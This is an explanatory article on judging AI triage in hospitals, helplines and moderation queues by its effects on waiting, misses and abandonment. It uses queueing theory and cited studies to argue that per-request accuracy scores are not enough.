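# Measuring AI triage by its effects on the whole service

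## AI triage, accuracy scores and how queues behave

AI triage is the use of artificial intelligence to decide which requests a service's staff see and in what order. A request is any call, message, patient or image that needs attention. Hospitals, helplines, emergency call centres, benefits offices and customer-support desks all use AI triage, usually because requests arrive faster than staff can comfortably deal with them. The software ranges from image classifiers to voice menus that understand speech, but it either changes people's place in the queue or takes them out of it.

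Prioritisation changes the order in which staff take requests but doesn't reduce the number of requests. Radiology is the most settled example. Radiologists work through a list of scans, normally in order of arrival. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised the first software that checks each scan for signs of one urgent condition, in that case stroke. Radiologists still read every scan, but they can read the suspicious ones first. According to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the FDA has cleared more than 87 such devices.

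Deflection closes a request, or sends it elsewhere, without staff handling it. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, credits intelligent call routing and voice recognition with handling 40 per cent of calls to its national line. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the average time to answer fell from 28 minutes in the 2024 fiscal year to 5.6 minutes in 2026. But a routed call may still end with a member of staff, and neither figure measures how many callers got what they rang for or had to ring again. The agency also completed 30 per cent more transactions online over the same two years, which may have reduced calls regardless of the AI. As an example of deflection by redirection, Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, describes a British plan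 for an app to direct patients to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department. It is due to reach 200,000 people in its first year, and health leaders have questioned the evidence for it.

### Scoring one request at a time

Developers and regulators mostly judge AI triage systems by how often they sort individual requests correctly. Sensitivity is the share of urgent requests that the AI flags. Specificity is the share of non-urgent requests that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy is the share of all requests that it sorts correctly.

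Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, went through the FDA's clearance summaries for 82 triage devices and found an average sensitivity of 95 per cent and an average specificity of 89 per cent. Their model assumes that one scan in ten shows the disease. Out of 1,000 requests, those figures give:

| | AI flags | AI does not flag | Total |
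|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not urgent | 99 | 801 | 900 |
| Total | 194 | 806 | 1,000 |

The AI sorts 95 + 801 = 896 requests correctly, an accuracy of 89.6 per cent. Software that flagged nothing would do slightly better, at 90 per cent, because 900 of the 1,000 requests are not urgent. This is why studies usually report sensitivity and specificity separately. The table also shows that about half of the flags are false alarms (99 of 194), and that the AI misses five urgent requests by treating them as non-urgent.

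The harm from a miss depends on what the service does with the flags. Under prioritisation, the five missed patients wait behind every flagged scan, probably for longer than they would have without the AI, but a radiologist still reads their scans. If a service instead used the same classifier for deflection and closed every unflagged request, staff would handle 194 requests instead of 1,000 and the flagged patients would wait far less, but nobody would see the five. The accuracy table is identical in both cases, so working out how they differ requires some account of how queues behave.

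### Arrivals, handling time and load

Queueing theory began in the early twentieth century with Agner Krarup Erlang's models of calls to the Copenhagen telephone exchange, and its basic quantities still suit a telephone line best. On an advice line with one adviser, the arrival rate is the number of calls per hour, and the handling time is how much of the adviser's time one call uses. If the handling time averages ten minutes, the adviser can deal with six calls an hour. Load is the work arriving per hour divided by the work staff can do per hour. At 4.8 calls an hour the load is 4.8 / 6 = 0.8, so the adviser is busy 80 per cent of the time.

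At a load of 1 or above, the queue grows without limit. If 6.6 calls arrive each hour, the adviser falls behind by 0.6 of a call every hour, or six calls over a ten-hour day. In practice the queue stays finite because some people hang up before they are served.

One relation holds in nearly every queue. Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little, who published a proof in 1961, is:

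number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

With 4.8 calls an hour and an average wait of 40 minutes (two-thirds of an hour), an average of 3.2 callers are on hold. In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) explains that each person in line can be counted and is accumulating waiting time at the same moment. Counting heads continuously over a day therefore gives the same total number of person-minutes as adding up everyone's individual waits. Dividing that total by the length of the day gives the average number waiting, and dividing it by the number of people gives the average wait. The average number waiting divided by the average wait is the arrival rate.

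The law holds under almost any conditions, whatever order staff take requests in, through rush hours and quiet spells, and for any subgroup taken alone, such as callers with urgent problems. Using it, a helpline that counts its calls and logs the number on hold every minute can work out its average wait without timing anyone. But Little observes that the law leaves its user in "the measurement business, not the forecasting business". It relates three past averages and cannot predict how long the wait would be if demand rose by a tenth. It also covers only the people who join the line. Callers whom an AI turns away drop out of both the arrival rate and the number waiting, so a shorter average wait among those who remain gives no information about them.

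### Why waits climb near full load

Forecasting a wait requires assumptions about how randomly requests arrive and how much their handling times vary. The simplest model has one member of staff, requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and handling times that follow an exponential distribution. This means that many requests are short, a few are long, and the time already spent on a request doesn't help predict how much remains. The average handling time is again ten minutes.

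The average wait then follows from Little's law in three lines. A newcomer waits ten minutes, on average, for each person ahead, including the one already talking to the adviser. The number of people ahead is the arrival rate times the average time each spends in the system, which is the wait plus ten minutes of handling. Since the arrival rate times ten minutes is the load,

wait = load × (wait + 10), so wait = 10 × load / (1 − load).

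| Load | Requests per hour | Mean wait (minutes) | Mean number waiting | Share waiting over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 10 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 40 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 90 | 8.1 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 190 | 18 | 70% |

Waits grow explosively because the wait appears on both sides of the equation. Each delayed caller leaves more people ahead of the next, whose own delay lengthens the queue again. Only the adviser's idle time counteracts this, and it cannot be saved up, so a free quarter of an hour at ten in the morning does not help with a rush at noon. At a load of 0.9, the adviser has on average only six free minutes an hour to absorb calls that happen to arrive close together.

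Raising the load from 0.9 to 0.95 takes only one extra call every three hours and twenty minutes, but it adds 100 minutes to the average wait. Removing the same number of calls from a service running at 0.55 shortens the average wait by about two minutes. A small amount of deflection can therefore help an overstretched service far more than one with spare capacity. Small increases in handling time can also have large effects. If checking the AI's output added half a minute to each ten-minute request in a service at 0.9, the load would rise to 0.945 and the average wait would double from 90 minutes to 180.

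### Uneven handling times

Exponential handling times are a convenience, and real ones may be more regular or much less so. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, drops that assumption while keeping random arrivals and a single member of staff:

wait = arrival rate × mean squared handling time / (2 × (1 − load))

Squaring the handling times gives a few long jobs a disproportionate effect on the mean wait. At a load of 0.9 and an average handling time of ten minutes, the mean wait is 45 minutes if every request takes exactly ten minutes, 90 minutes if handling times are exponentially distributed, and 146 minutes if 90% of requests take five minutes and 10% take 55.

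This is because callers are more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one. In the service with the 55-minute requests, those requests are a tenth of the total but take up 55 per cent of the adviser's working time, so a caller who finds the adviser busy has probably arrived during one of them. Anyone else who calls before it ends also has to queue. Short calls finish early, but the time they free up is wasted if nobody calls.

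Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the formula to show that AI can speed up the average job and still lengthen the queue. They rewrite it as a product of three factors: congestion, which is load / (1 − load); variability, which is (1 + c²) / 2, where c² is the variance of handling time divided by its mean squared; and the mean handling time itself. In their illustration, a person working alone takes an hour per task with little variation (c² of 0.10). When an AI writes the first draft, the average falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25, because most tasks need only half an hour of checking while a few need long repairs. At one task every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without the AI and 42 with it. Above roughly 0.76 arrivals an hour, the wait is shorter with the AI, because near full load a shorter average job reduces waiting more than a predictable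 one does. These values are illustrative, so the threshold will differ from one service to another. The calculation shows that average handling time, which many call centres already track, is not enough on its own to tell whether people will wait longer.

### More than one member of staff

The single-server model leaves out a good deal, including peaks in demand, callers who give up and sometimes ring back, and staff who may hurry when the line is long. The waits in the table are also long-run averages. A queue at a load of 0.95 needs many days of steady demand to settle around 190 minutes, so a service that is at that load for only one afternoon will not reach that average. Fluctuating load mostly makes waits longer, however, because waits rise more steeply at higher loads. A service that alternates between long spells at 0.7 and long spells at 0.9 has an average load of 0.8 and an average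 wait of about an hour, against 40 minutes for one that stays at 0.8.

The most important omission is the size of the team. When several advisers share one queue, with the load at 0.9 and the average call at ten minutes, the mean wait falls from 90 minutes with one adviser to 43 with two, 15 with five, seven with ten and three with twenty. Waits fall because a long call blocks only one adviser, and no adviser sits idle while a colleague has callers on hold. Waits still rise sharply with pooling, but only closer to full load. At a load of 0.995, twenty advisers have a tenth of one person's time to spare between them, and their callers wait 97 minutes on average. Pooling also requires staff who can stand in for one another, which is impossible in a hospital with a single radiologist at night.

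Thompson and colleagues find that a triage device with typical sensitivity and specificity saves the most time in a busy, short-staffed clinic, and little where several radiologists already read scans promptly. They acknowledge that their assumption of exponentially distributed reading times still needs checking against clinical data. They also suggest that many real-world complications matter less than feared, because a complication that delays patients equally with and without the AI doesn't affect the difference in waiting time. This argument is reasonable for prioritisation, where staff have the same work either way, but much weaker for deflection, which changes the work staff have to do.

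Their simulation rests on a sound idea. Each simulated scan enters two copies of the same clinic, with the same arrival time and reading time, and only one copy has the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues extended the method to several diseases at once and found that patients with the condition an AI looks for wait less, while patients with other urgent conditions can wait substantially longer. An average over flagged patients would have hidden those longer waits, just as an average over answered calls leaves out the callers an AI sent away. The measurements therefore need to compare what happens to everyone who needs the service with what would have happened to them in the same service without the AI.

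## What accuracy per request can and cannot tell you

A buyer usually has to choose an AI triage system before it has handled any live requests. At that point, the developer can test its accuracy without affecting anyone's care, by running it on past requests that experts have labelled as urgent or not and counting the errors. Measuring waiting times, however, requires a running service, or at least a model of one with believable figures for arrivals and staffing.

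Accuracy scores also allow fair comparison between products. Two classifiers can sort the same 1,000 scans, but two hospitals that each report a shorter wait may differ in staffing, demand and opening hours. For the same reason, an accuracy score reflects the software alone. If a helpline's wait falls after it installs AI triage, the cause may be the AI, three new advisers or a quiet month.

Sensitivity and specificity should transfer between sites better than waiting times do. Sensitivity is measured only on urgent cases and specificity only on non-urgent ones, so a hospital with twice the usual share of urgent patients can still expect roughly the same figures. A waiting time measured at a clinic with five radiologists is almost no help in predicting the wait at a clinic with one. Forecasting that wait also requires the accuracy figures, since simulations like that of Thompson and colleagues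 use them as inputs.

### How reviewers and regulators score AI triage

Researchers still judge AI triage mainly by accuracy. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI and remote triage, 23 of them set entirely in emergency departments. Its only pooled result is an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.874, from four studies of software that predicts which adults will need critical care or deteriorate. AUC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen urgent patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the same four studies, the AI scored between 0.86 and 0.89 and conventional triage between 0.74 and 0.80.

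That is a consistent advantage, but an AUC covers every possible threshold, so it does not show how many patients the software would flag at the threshold a hospital used. Ashour and colleagues conclude that the advantage does not establish better patient outcomes or readiness for use. Their review includes reports of 15 to 40 per cent shorter times to clinical assessment, but those reports concern remote assessment of patients, not AI classifiers.

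They also project that, for every 10,000 visits to a department, AI triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. The projection assumes that workload rises in proportion to the number of errors. Staff time may well rise that way, but waiting time doesn't, because it climbs steeply when the department is near full load.

US rules for radiology software go somewhat beyond accuracy. The FDA (2020) codified a category for triage and notification software that it had created by order in February 2018. The rule (reproduced by FindLaw) requires manufacturers to demonstrate "effective triage", for example through a shorter time to review for prioritised images, and to report the software's diagnostic accuracy and stand-alone performance. In practice, however, accuracy can be used in place of time saved. For software that prioritises scans with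 possible lesions, the FDA's *Product Classification* equates effective triage with high sensitivity and specificity and an AUC above 95 per cent.

The substitution is safer in radiology than it would be elsewhere, because the rule covers only software that leaves every scan in the reading queue. But measuring time to review only for prioritised images leaves out the patients behind them in the queue. These include patients with other urgent conditions, whose waits Mastrianni and colleagues found could lengthen. Prioritisation may not help the patients it targets either. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of chest X-rays requested by British primary care, found that prioritisation had no significant effect on the route to a lung cancer diagnosis.

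### A fixed price for a miss

Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software flags a request. People usually choose it by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Researchers at Stanford University and Cerebral, an American online mental-health company, did this for a detector of crisis messages. Cerebral's patients write to their clinicians about anything from appointments to medication, and roughly one message in 180 suggests a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence.

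Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a two-stage system. A filter first looks for any of 275 words and phrases that are common in crisis messages. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then uses the frequencies of words and short phrases to estimate the probability that each matching message is a crisis. Every ten minutes the system posts the likely crises to a chat channel, where crisis specialists review them. Ordinary support staff still handle the other messages and pass on any crisis they find, so the system prioritises messages rather than deflecting them.

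To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many harmless messages they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, they settled on 20. Flagging a message whose probability of being a crisis is p is then worthwhile if

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

That cut-off assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. The team instead searched for the threshold with the lowest total cost on its own data, and the live system used 1 per cent. Swaminathan told Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) that the people who use a model, not those who build it, should choose its threshold.

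In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 patient messages. Its sensitivity was 97.5 per cent and its specificity, among messages that passed the filter, was 97 per cent. About two-thirds of the flagged messages were real crises. An earlier test on 481 messages had given a specificity of only 12 per cent. The team attributes most of the difference to the many messages in the earlier sample that patients had sent in the week before a crisis, which were hard to tell from crisis messages. Accuracy scores carry over between settings only when the requests are alike. The sensitivity figure may be slightly too high, because a missed crisis was counted only if support staff noticed it. They found 17, four of which contained none of the listed phrases, including one in which the patient had written "tired of being alive".

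The effect on waiting was large. The daily median time between a patient sending a flagged message and a specialist triaging it was 8 to 13 minutes. Before the launch, replies to chat messages took more than nine hours on average. This comparison has no control group, uses a median for one period and an average for the other, and leaves out the crises that the system missed. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of nine hours.

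Almost all of the remaining wait came before the system posted a message. The specialists then took a minute or less, which suggests they had time to spare. The published rates imply about 25 flags a day, eight or nine of them false alarms. With so few, a fixed ratio of 20 probably delayed nobody.

### Why the price changes with load

A false alarm uses staff time, and in a busy service other people wait while staff deal with it. Take again the advice line with one adviser and ten-minute calls, where the mean wait is 10 × load / (1 − load). The slope of that formula is the rise in everyone's average wait as calls increase. Multiplying the slope by the number of calls per hour gives the waiting that one extra call imposes on other callers:

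extra waiting for others = 10 × load / (1 − load)² minutes.

Suppose the service's managers agree on a ratio of 20 while the load is 0.5. A false alarm then takes ten minutes of the adviser's time and adds 20 minutes of waiting for other people. If every minute counts equally, that is 30 minutes, and a miss is 20 times as bad, or 600 minutes. The table keeps the miss at 600 minutes and changes only the load.

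| Load | Waiting added for other callers (minutes) | Total cost of a false alarm (minutes) | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 88 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 210 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 910 | 0.7 |

At a load of 0.9, a false alarm does more harm than a miss. This doesn't mean staff should ignore people in crisis on busy days. The 900 minutes of delay fall on other callers, some of whom may be in crisis themselves, and a minute's wait matters far more for them than for someone changing an appointment. A separate line for urgent calls would distribute the delay differently, and a larger team could keep the ratio steady until closer to full load. But the right ratio will usually differ between a quiet morning and a busy evening.

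Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, make the same point in a general model. Their software decides a case itself or passes it to a shared team of experts. Researchers who train AI to defer to people usually give each human review a fixed cost. Wang and Rachev accept this for workers paid by the task, but not for a team of fixed size, where each new case delays those behind it. They prove that the best threshold for passing a case to the experts rises with the backlog. It falls when the software becomes less reliable, because the experts then need to catch more of its errors. If cases arrive fast enough and the software is unreliable enough, no threshold can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely.

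The result is purely mathematical, and it requires a service to measure delay and errors in the same unit, which is much easier for a bank checking card fraud than for a hospital. The process it describes also partly corrects itself, because a higher threshold sends staff less work, and when they have less work, the next review causes less delay. The break-even miss rate, the share of urgent requests an AI can wrongly close before it does more harm than good, therefore also depends on how busy the service is.

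A strict limit on capacity has a similar effect, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains for a screening programme that refers patients to doctors. If the doctors can see 200 people a day, the software can flag one patient in five when 1,000 arrive but only one in ten when 2,000 do. The best threshold therefore changes with the number of patients, although the classifier and its AUC stay the same.

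### Training and choosing AI by its effect on the queue

If a classifier's purpose is to put people in a sensible order, developers can train it to do that directly. *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing*, by the operations researchers Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem, compares this with the usual practice, in which software first diagnoses a patient from an X-ray and then looks up the priority for that diagnosis. According to Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026), the paper proves that the two methods perform equally well only if the diagnosis is always right. If it is sometimes wrong, the direct method leads to less total delay, with urgent patients' delays counting for more.

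The most likely diagnosis can lead to a worse triage decision because it leaves out the chance of a more serious condition. Suppose an X-ray has a 60 per cent chance of showing nothing serious and a 40 per cent chance of showing a collapsed lung. Software that names the most likely diagnosis reports nothing serious, which is probably correct, and sends the patient to the routine queue. Software that weighs the harm a delay could cause makes the better decision and puts the patient near the front, because a 40 per cent chance of a collapsed lung is far too high for a long wait.

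The three researchers then tested the methods on 112,120 chest X-rays in a simulated radiology department. Clinicians ranked the urgency of 13 lung conditions, and the researchers trained the same image-recognition network, MobileNet, in each of the two ways to sort patients into four queues, from critical to routine. The direct method cut total waiting costs by more than 30 per cent. That reduction depends on the urgency rankings and the simulated department, and no one has yet confirmed it in a live service. The method also loses some of the advantages of an accuracy score, because a place in the queue depends on local demand and priorities, while a diagnosis means the same thing in every hospital. If either demand or priorities changed, a hospital might have to retrain the software.

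Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, keep the classifier but choose it by the cost of the queue it produces. Their example is content moderation, in which human reviewers check online comments and toxic ones do more damage the longer they stay up. They simulated a reviewer at a load of about 1, using real comments from a public dataset. The comments fell into ten classes, according to whether they were toxic and which of five groups, such as women or Black people, they mentioned. Toxic comments took longer to review. The cost of delay grew with the square of the waiting time and was 10 to 25 times as high for toxic comments as for others.

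The classifier predicted which comments were toxic, and its predictions determined the order of review. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still make many errors in the class where delay does most harm. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model in three ways. The version with the best average accuracy, 88 per cent, scored 55 per cent on its worst class. The other two both averaged 84 per cent, and scored 68 and 67 per cent on their worst classes.

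Lee and colleagues then produced 500 more versions by varying how heavily each class counted in the last stage of training. For each version, they used a formula to calculate the ratio of its queue cost to that of a perfect classifier. The formula uses the error rates for each class, the arrival rates, the handling times and the costs of delay, and doesn't require simulating the queue. Among versions with an overall accuracy between 80 and 85 per cent, the ratio varied by up to 15 to 20 per cent, and some of the less accurate versions had lower queue costs than more accurate ones. To check the formula, they simulated a handful of classifiers and thresholds 50,000 times each, and the simulation ranked them in the same order as the formula.

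The version with the lowest queue cost, out of 500, was only 2 to 3 per cent below models trained by conventional methods, which give costly classes more weight. But the conventional methods ranked differently when toxic comments became rarer, so a developer could not have known in advance which one to use. The formula assumes a service at full capacity, and the differences would matter less in one with time to spare.

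Reviewers in this experiment eventually read every comment, so the classifier's errors changed who waited but not how much work there was. Lee and colleagues also consider a filter that removes apparently harmless comments before review, where the designer must choose a threshold and the number of reviewers together. If either the cost of wrongly filtering comments or the cost of hiring reviewers far outweighs the other costs, accuracy-based measures can lead to much the same choice as total cost. They fail when the designer has to balance several costs, including congestion.

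### When an accuracy score is enough

An accuracy score is enough for choosing an AI triage system if the load is low, the staff who handle its flags have no other requests waiting, and an error does the same harm however long the queue is.

The load has to be low even at the busiest times of the week, which an average can hide. In the simple model above, with one member of staff, an extra request delays other people by less than its own handling time only while the load is below about 0.38. The limit is higher for a large team. Sun, Argon and Ziya modelled services that must spend time finding out which customers are important, and concluded that the information is more useful when load is neither too low nor too high. At low load, staff soon reach everyone in any order. The upper limit probably matters less for AI, which sorts a request in seconds and takes no staff time.

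Staff are not shared if, for example, a company pays outside reviewers a set fee per flagged item and can always find more reviewers. A false alarm then costs only the fee, so a fixed ratio is reasonable. A nurse who checks the AI's flags between patients is shared, even if checking takes up only a small part of the day.

What happens to a request after an error largely determines whether the harm depends on the queue. If software wrongly tells someone that they cannot claim a benefit, and they give up, the loss is the same on a quiet day as on a busy one. But a crisis message that the Stanford detector missed went back to the ordinary chat queue. If Cerebral had hired more support staff and cut the wait in that queue from nine hours to 20 minutes, each miss would have done far less harm, and the specialists would have had good reason to choose a different threshold for the same software.

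## Setting the boundary, the outcomes and the baseline

The harm from an error depends on where the request goes next, so forecasting the effect of AI triage requires a map of every place a request can go. The map should begin when someone first tries to reach the service, which may be well before they join a queue, and end when they no longer need help.

A caller to an advice line may speak to an adviser, get an answer from software, follow its directions to another organisation, or hang up. Some who leave without help ring again the next day, which counts as a return contact, and some turn up at a different service. For each route, managers need to know how many people take it, how long they spend at each step and how much staff time they use. This is hardest to measure for routes that continue outside the service's own records, and deflection sends more people down those routes.

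### Finding the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the step with the highest load. Speeding up an earlier step mostly moves people into the bottleneck's queue sooner, so their total time barely changes.

In *Workflow Bottlenecks and Staff Readiness in an NHS Emergency Urology Clinic*, Chen, Cotton and colleagues (2026) timed 80 visits to a London walk-in clinic that was considering AI triage but had not installed it. A nurse triages each patient, then a junior doctor assesses them and may order tests. The average visit took 2 hours 42 minutes, and 64 per cent of that time came after the doctor's assessment. Even if triage and the wait for a doctor took no time, the average visit would last about 1 hour 44 minutes. A real AI system would save less, because patients who reached the doctor sooner might wait longer for a scan.

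Tests accounted for most of the difference between long and short visits. Patients who had them stayed for 3 hours 17 minutes on average, against 2 hours 15 minutes for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest studying software that prompts the nurse to order likely tests on arrival, so that patients wait for the results and the doctor at the same time. That would help if doctors order tests too late, but not if the scanner is already fully booked. The clinic cannot tell from the timings which problem it has, because a blood test takes time even in an empty laboratory. It would also need to log when its machines and staff were busy. The sample is also small, with test records for only 51 of the 80 patients.

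The front of the clinic also had problems. Only 35.5 per cent of patients saw a doctor within 30 minutes. A single nurse handled both triage and procedures, so triage stopped whenever that nurse was busy with a catheter or a dressing. AI triage that relied on the same nurse to take vital signs would stop as well.

### Following people across departments

Kaiser Permanente, which insures its members and also runs the hospitals and clinics that treat them, is in a dispute with the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) that depends partly on where the boundary of the service is drawn. The union represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental-health staff in Northern California. In its latest complaint to the state regulator, NUHW (2026) alleges that an algorithm reads patients' multiple-choice answers in an online "e-visit" and recommends a level of care without a licensed clinician's oversight,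 which would break California law. The union argues that recommendations arrive too quickly for anyone to have reviewed the answers, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The regulator is investigating.

Kaiser denies the charge. Its spokesperson said in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) that licensed clinicians make all triage and treatment decisions and that technology only supports them. In February 2026 Kaiser agreed to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for care. The US Department of Labor said Kaiser had improperly used questionnaires to prevent patients from receiving care, but Kaiser says the case did not involve AI. NUHW acknowledged in an earlier statement, *Therapists say system routinely results in patients at risk of suicide* (2025), that the state had not directly cited Kaiser over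 algorithmic triage.

Both Kaiser and the union have interests to protect. KQED reports that the latest complaint came during year-long contract talks in which, according to the union, Kaiser resisted promising not to replace therapists with AI. The union also helps fund Capital & Main, which produced Romeo's article.

The therapists' accounts are still useful because they describe work that an intake system's own figures would leave out. One triage clinician told Romeo that her team had shrunk from nine people to three, and that on a typical day up to a third of her calls came from patients who had struggled to get the right care. A psychologist in a chronic-pain programme said that some patients she referred for psychiatric care were not contacted, or ended up in group classes, until she telephoned a colleague herself. An intake department could count each of those patients as dealt with,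 even though the pain programme had spent extra hours on them.

The clinicians, however, mostly meet patients for whom something went wrong. Someone who did well with a sleep app has no reason to ring a triage nurse. Settling the matter would require following everyone who started the questionnaire in a given month, including those who gave up, through every department for several months. The study would need to compare the time until each patient saw a suitable clinician, changes in their level of care, repeat calls and emergency visits with the same figures for patients from before the change. Kaiser is better placed than most organisations to do this because it is both insurer and provider.

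### Waits by true urgency

Grouping waiting times by the AI's own labels hides its misses, because it counts each missed patient as non-urgent. Take the earlier example of 1,000 scans, where the AI flags 95 of the 100 urgent ones and 99 of the others. Suppose scans wait 60 minutes on average without AI, and flagged scans wait five minutes with it. If reading times are similar, changing the order leaves the overall average at 60 minutes, so unflagged scans now wait about 73. Truly urgent scans then wait 8.4 minutes on average, which is longer than the five minutes for flagged scans but still much shorter than 60.

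True urgency has to be judged by what staff find out later, such as a final diagnosis or a counsellor's rating at the end of a conversation. Staff never see the requests that an AI closes, so someone has to review a large random sample of them. If the 806 unflagged scans contained five misses, a sample of 100 would contain none about half the time.

Triage labels can be very inaccurate, as a crisis service in Hong Kong found. Open Up, which counsels young people by text message, once used a chatbot that asked users about their condition and gave priority to those at high risk. *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, by Chiang and Law, reports that the chatbot rated 30 per cent of its cases as high risk or in crisis, while counsellors gave those ratings to only 1 per cent of the cases they screened. Spot checks showed that some users were exaggerating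 to jump the queue, and Open Up suspended the chatbot in November 2019. The average wait for the chatbot's "high-risk" group would mostly have reflected the waits of people who weren't in crisis.

### Long waits and late clocks

The mean also doesn't show how long the longest waits are. On the advice line with one adviser, ten-minute calls and a load of 0.8, the mean wait is 40 minutes. Half of callers wait less than 24 minutes, but one in twenty waits more than 2 hours 19 minutes, and one in a hundred more than 3 hours 39 minutes. These last few callers carry the tail risk, the chance of a rare and very bad outcome, especially if one of them is urgent. Services should therefore report the 95th and 99th percentiles for urgent requests alongside the mean. They need to keep a record of every wait, because averaging each hour's 95th percentile doesn't give the 95th percentile for the day.

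The length of a recorded wait also depends on when the clock starts. RCEM (2023), the professional body for emergency doctors in the UK, objected that official figures on 12-hour waits counted from the decision to admit a patient, not from arrival. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) found that medical patients in their study waited an average of 3.5 hours for that decision and averaged 9.7 hours in the emergency department in total. A patient who waited 3.5 hours for a decision could therefore spend more than 15 hours there without appearing in the 12-hour figures. Similarly, a phone line that starts its clock after the AI has finished its questions leaves out the time callers spent answering them.

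### Counting people who give up

Suppose 100 people ring an advice line, and the line then adds an AI voice menu that callers must get through before queuing for an adviser.

| | Before the menu | With the menu |
|---|---|---|
| People who call | 100 | 100 |
| Give up in the menu | 0 | 30 |
| Join the queue | 100 | 70 |
| Hang up in the queue | 10 | 5 |
| Reach an adviser | 90 | 65 |
| Average wait of answered callers | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
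| Abandonment as a share of the queue | 10% | 7% |
| Never reach an adviser | 10 | 35 |

The wait for answered calls fell by two-thirds and the abandonment rate improved, but a manager who looked only at these figures would miss that the number of people who never reached an adviser more than tripled. Some of the 35 may have got what they needed from the menu. Others will ring again, and if the service counts calls rather than people, they will look like new demand. The service would have to follow up a sample of them to find out how many are in each group.

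Open Up, for example, had pledged an 85 per cent chance of reaching a counsellor within ten minutes. In Chiang and Law's simulation of November 2020, users who stayed in the queue had at least that chance, but half of those who had accepted the terms of service left without speaking to anyone. To reach 85 per cent of everyone who accepted the terms, the service would have needed far more counsellors, and the share of all visitors served would have had to rise from 37 to 64 per cent.

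Changing the definition of abandonment can also lower the rate. Georgia requires the company that runs its crisis lines to keep abandoned calls at 3 per cent or less. After the company dropped a subcontractor that managed staffing, the rate reached 18 per cent, according to KFF Health News' *When Suicidal Calls Come In, Who Answers?*. The state then stopped counting callers who hung up within 30 seconds and those rerouted to backup centres, and the rate fell. These exclusions can be sensible, since very short calls may be misdials and backup centres answer many rerouted callers. But a service that changes its definition when it installs AI will not know which change affected the figure.

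### Linking delay to harm

Measuring harm from waiting times requires a curve that relates the two. On a linear curve, each extra minute does the same harm. On a threshold curve, a wait does no harm until it passes some limit. On an accelerating curve, each minute does more harm than the one before, and on a flattening curve, the early minutes do most of the harm.

Suppose two services each handle ten equally urgent requests, with an average wait of 60 minutes. In the even service, everyone waits 60 minutes. In the uneven one, five people wait 10 minutes and five wait 110.

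| Harm from each wait | Even service | Uneven service |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1 unit per minute | 600 | 600 |
| Threshold: 100 units if over 90 minutes | 0 | 500 |
| Accelerating: minutes squared, divided by 60 | 600 | 1,017 |
| Flattening: square root of (60 × minutes) | 600 | 529 |

Prioritisation makes waits uneven. If the AI's errors scatter equally urgent people between the front and back of the queue, the harm from delay stays the same when harm rises linearly with waiting time, increases when it rises faster and faster, and falls slightly when it levels off. Total harm, the sum of harm from delay, misses and unserved requests, therefore depends on how harm grows with waiting time as well as on the waits themselves.

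Emergency departments have some of the best data on delay. *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (ONS, 2025) covers 6.7 million people who went to major departments in 2021 and 2022 and did not need immediate care. Compared with people who spent two hours there, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.1 times as high for those who spent three hours, 1.6 times for six, 1.9 for nine and 2.1 for twelve. The curve starts to climb after about two hours and then flattens. These ratios need converting to absolute risks before anyone adds them up. For a 20-year-old, the odds at twelve hours were 4.6 times those at two, the largest relative increase of any age, but the risk rose only from 0.02 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. An 80-year-old's risk after two hours was already 0.8 per cent.

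An earlier study followed 5.2 million patients admitted to English hospitals between 2016 and 2018. *Corridor care and boarding harm*, by the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's, reports that their death rate began to rise five hours after arrival. Another St Emlyn's article, *JC: Emergency Department Delays and Mortality*, reports one extra death for every 191 patients who waited four to six hours, every 82 who waited six to eight, and every 72 who waited eight to twelve.

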